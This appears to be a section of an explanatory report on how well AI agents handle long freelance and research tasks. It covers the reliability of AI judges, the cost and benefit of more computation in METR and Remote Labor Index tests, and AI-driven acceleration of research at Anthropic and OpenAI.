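But judging such work is also difficult. The Center built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept a project, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched people's. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it recognised every good project, only about a third of those it accepted were good enough. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It accepted too many projects partly because it had trouble using the professional software a person would use to inspect the work. For example, a reviewer has to open the 3D file to discover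 that the bathroom picture is a fake.

Knowledge of a particular workplace is harder to test. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since the instructions contain everything the person needs. An experienced employee also knows which colleague to ask, what the boss dislikes and why last year's attempt failed. Hong and colleagues tried to supply some of this knowledge by giving Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics. The model missed what the examples had in common and still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple one. An agent also needs somebody to put criticism of its first chart in its notes, which a human designer would remember unaided.

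Tests made up of separate projects give little evidence about this kind of knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests contain well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but don't think even high scores would mean AI could take over whole occupations. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer finds out what the client wants.

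### Would more computation help?

Agents seldom fail because they run out of time. They work faster than people on most tasks they complete, and the Remote Labor Index now gives them up to 24 hours for each project. More computation could still help by letting an agent make many attempts and keep the best one, or spend longer improving a single attempt.

Repeated attempts help when an agent succeeds only sometimes. On the METR tasks where GPT-5 had mixed results, a program that could recognise a correct answer could rerun the model until it produced one. This would raise GPT-5's success rate to about two-thirds, including the third of tasks it always solved. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at the remaining third, which would need a better model, or at least far more attempts. On freelance projects, the AI judge accepts so much bad work that a person would have to look through the attempts to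 find a good one.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of what AI models achieve with larger budgets. METR based the test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people put in about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on its own operation and its experiments. Opus 4.8 improved on that version by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

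At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%. Agents delivered more improvement per dollar on small budgets, but people were cheaper beyond a break-even point of at most about $3,300. METR has seen a similar pattern in other tests, where agents quickly find the easy improvements, then fall behind as budgets grow and the problems get harder. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original. People also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the difference can't simply be that people waste less effort.

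How much an agent gains from more time depends on the model. In a test of long research tasks by the company Bespoke Labs (*Introducing AutoResearchExam*), Astra led for most of the allotted time, but Anthropic's Fable overtook it near the end.

On the Remote Labor Index, more computation probably accounts for some of the recent progress. The spending limit was $30 per project in the early tests. It later rose to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The harness improved at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. Larger budgets also soon become uneconomic. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost

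$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950,

compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers' work. The real cost was lower, because many projects finished under the limit, but this doesn't include paying someone to find the acceptable results.

These experiments cover the computation used while an agent runs, not the computation used to train it. More training might improve a model's judgement, which could partly explain Fable 5's lead over older models. We can't separate this effect from that of better training methods without knowing how much computation went into training each model.

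### Long projects that worked

Agents have nonetheless completed some very long tasks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours and built a complete chat application similar to Slack. A year later, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. These results show that length alone doesn't put a task beyond today's models. They are weaker evidence of how often agents succeed, because companies don't usually announce failed runs. Both kinds of work also let the agent check its progress, by running the application or testing each step of a proof.

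AI has also sped up research without taking it over. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a report by METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that the acceleration doesn't come from faster growth in computing power. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

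According to the same report, Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and a company speeds up less than individual tasks do. It also warned that its own estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

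OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents highly too. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. In a separate question about giving up staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.
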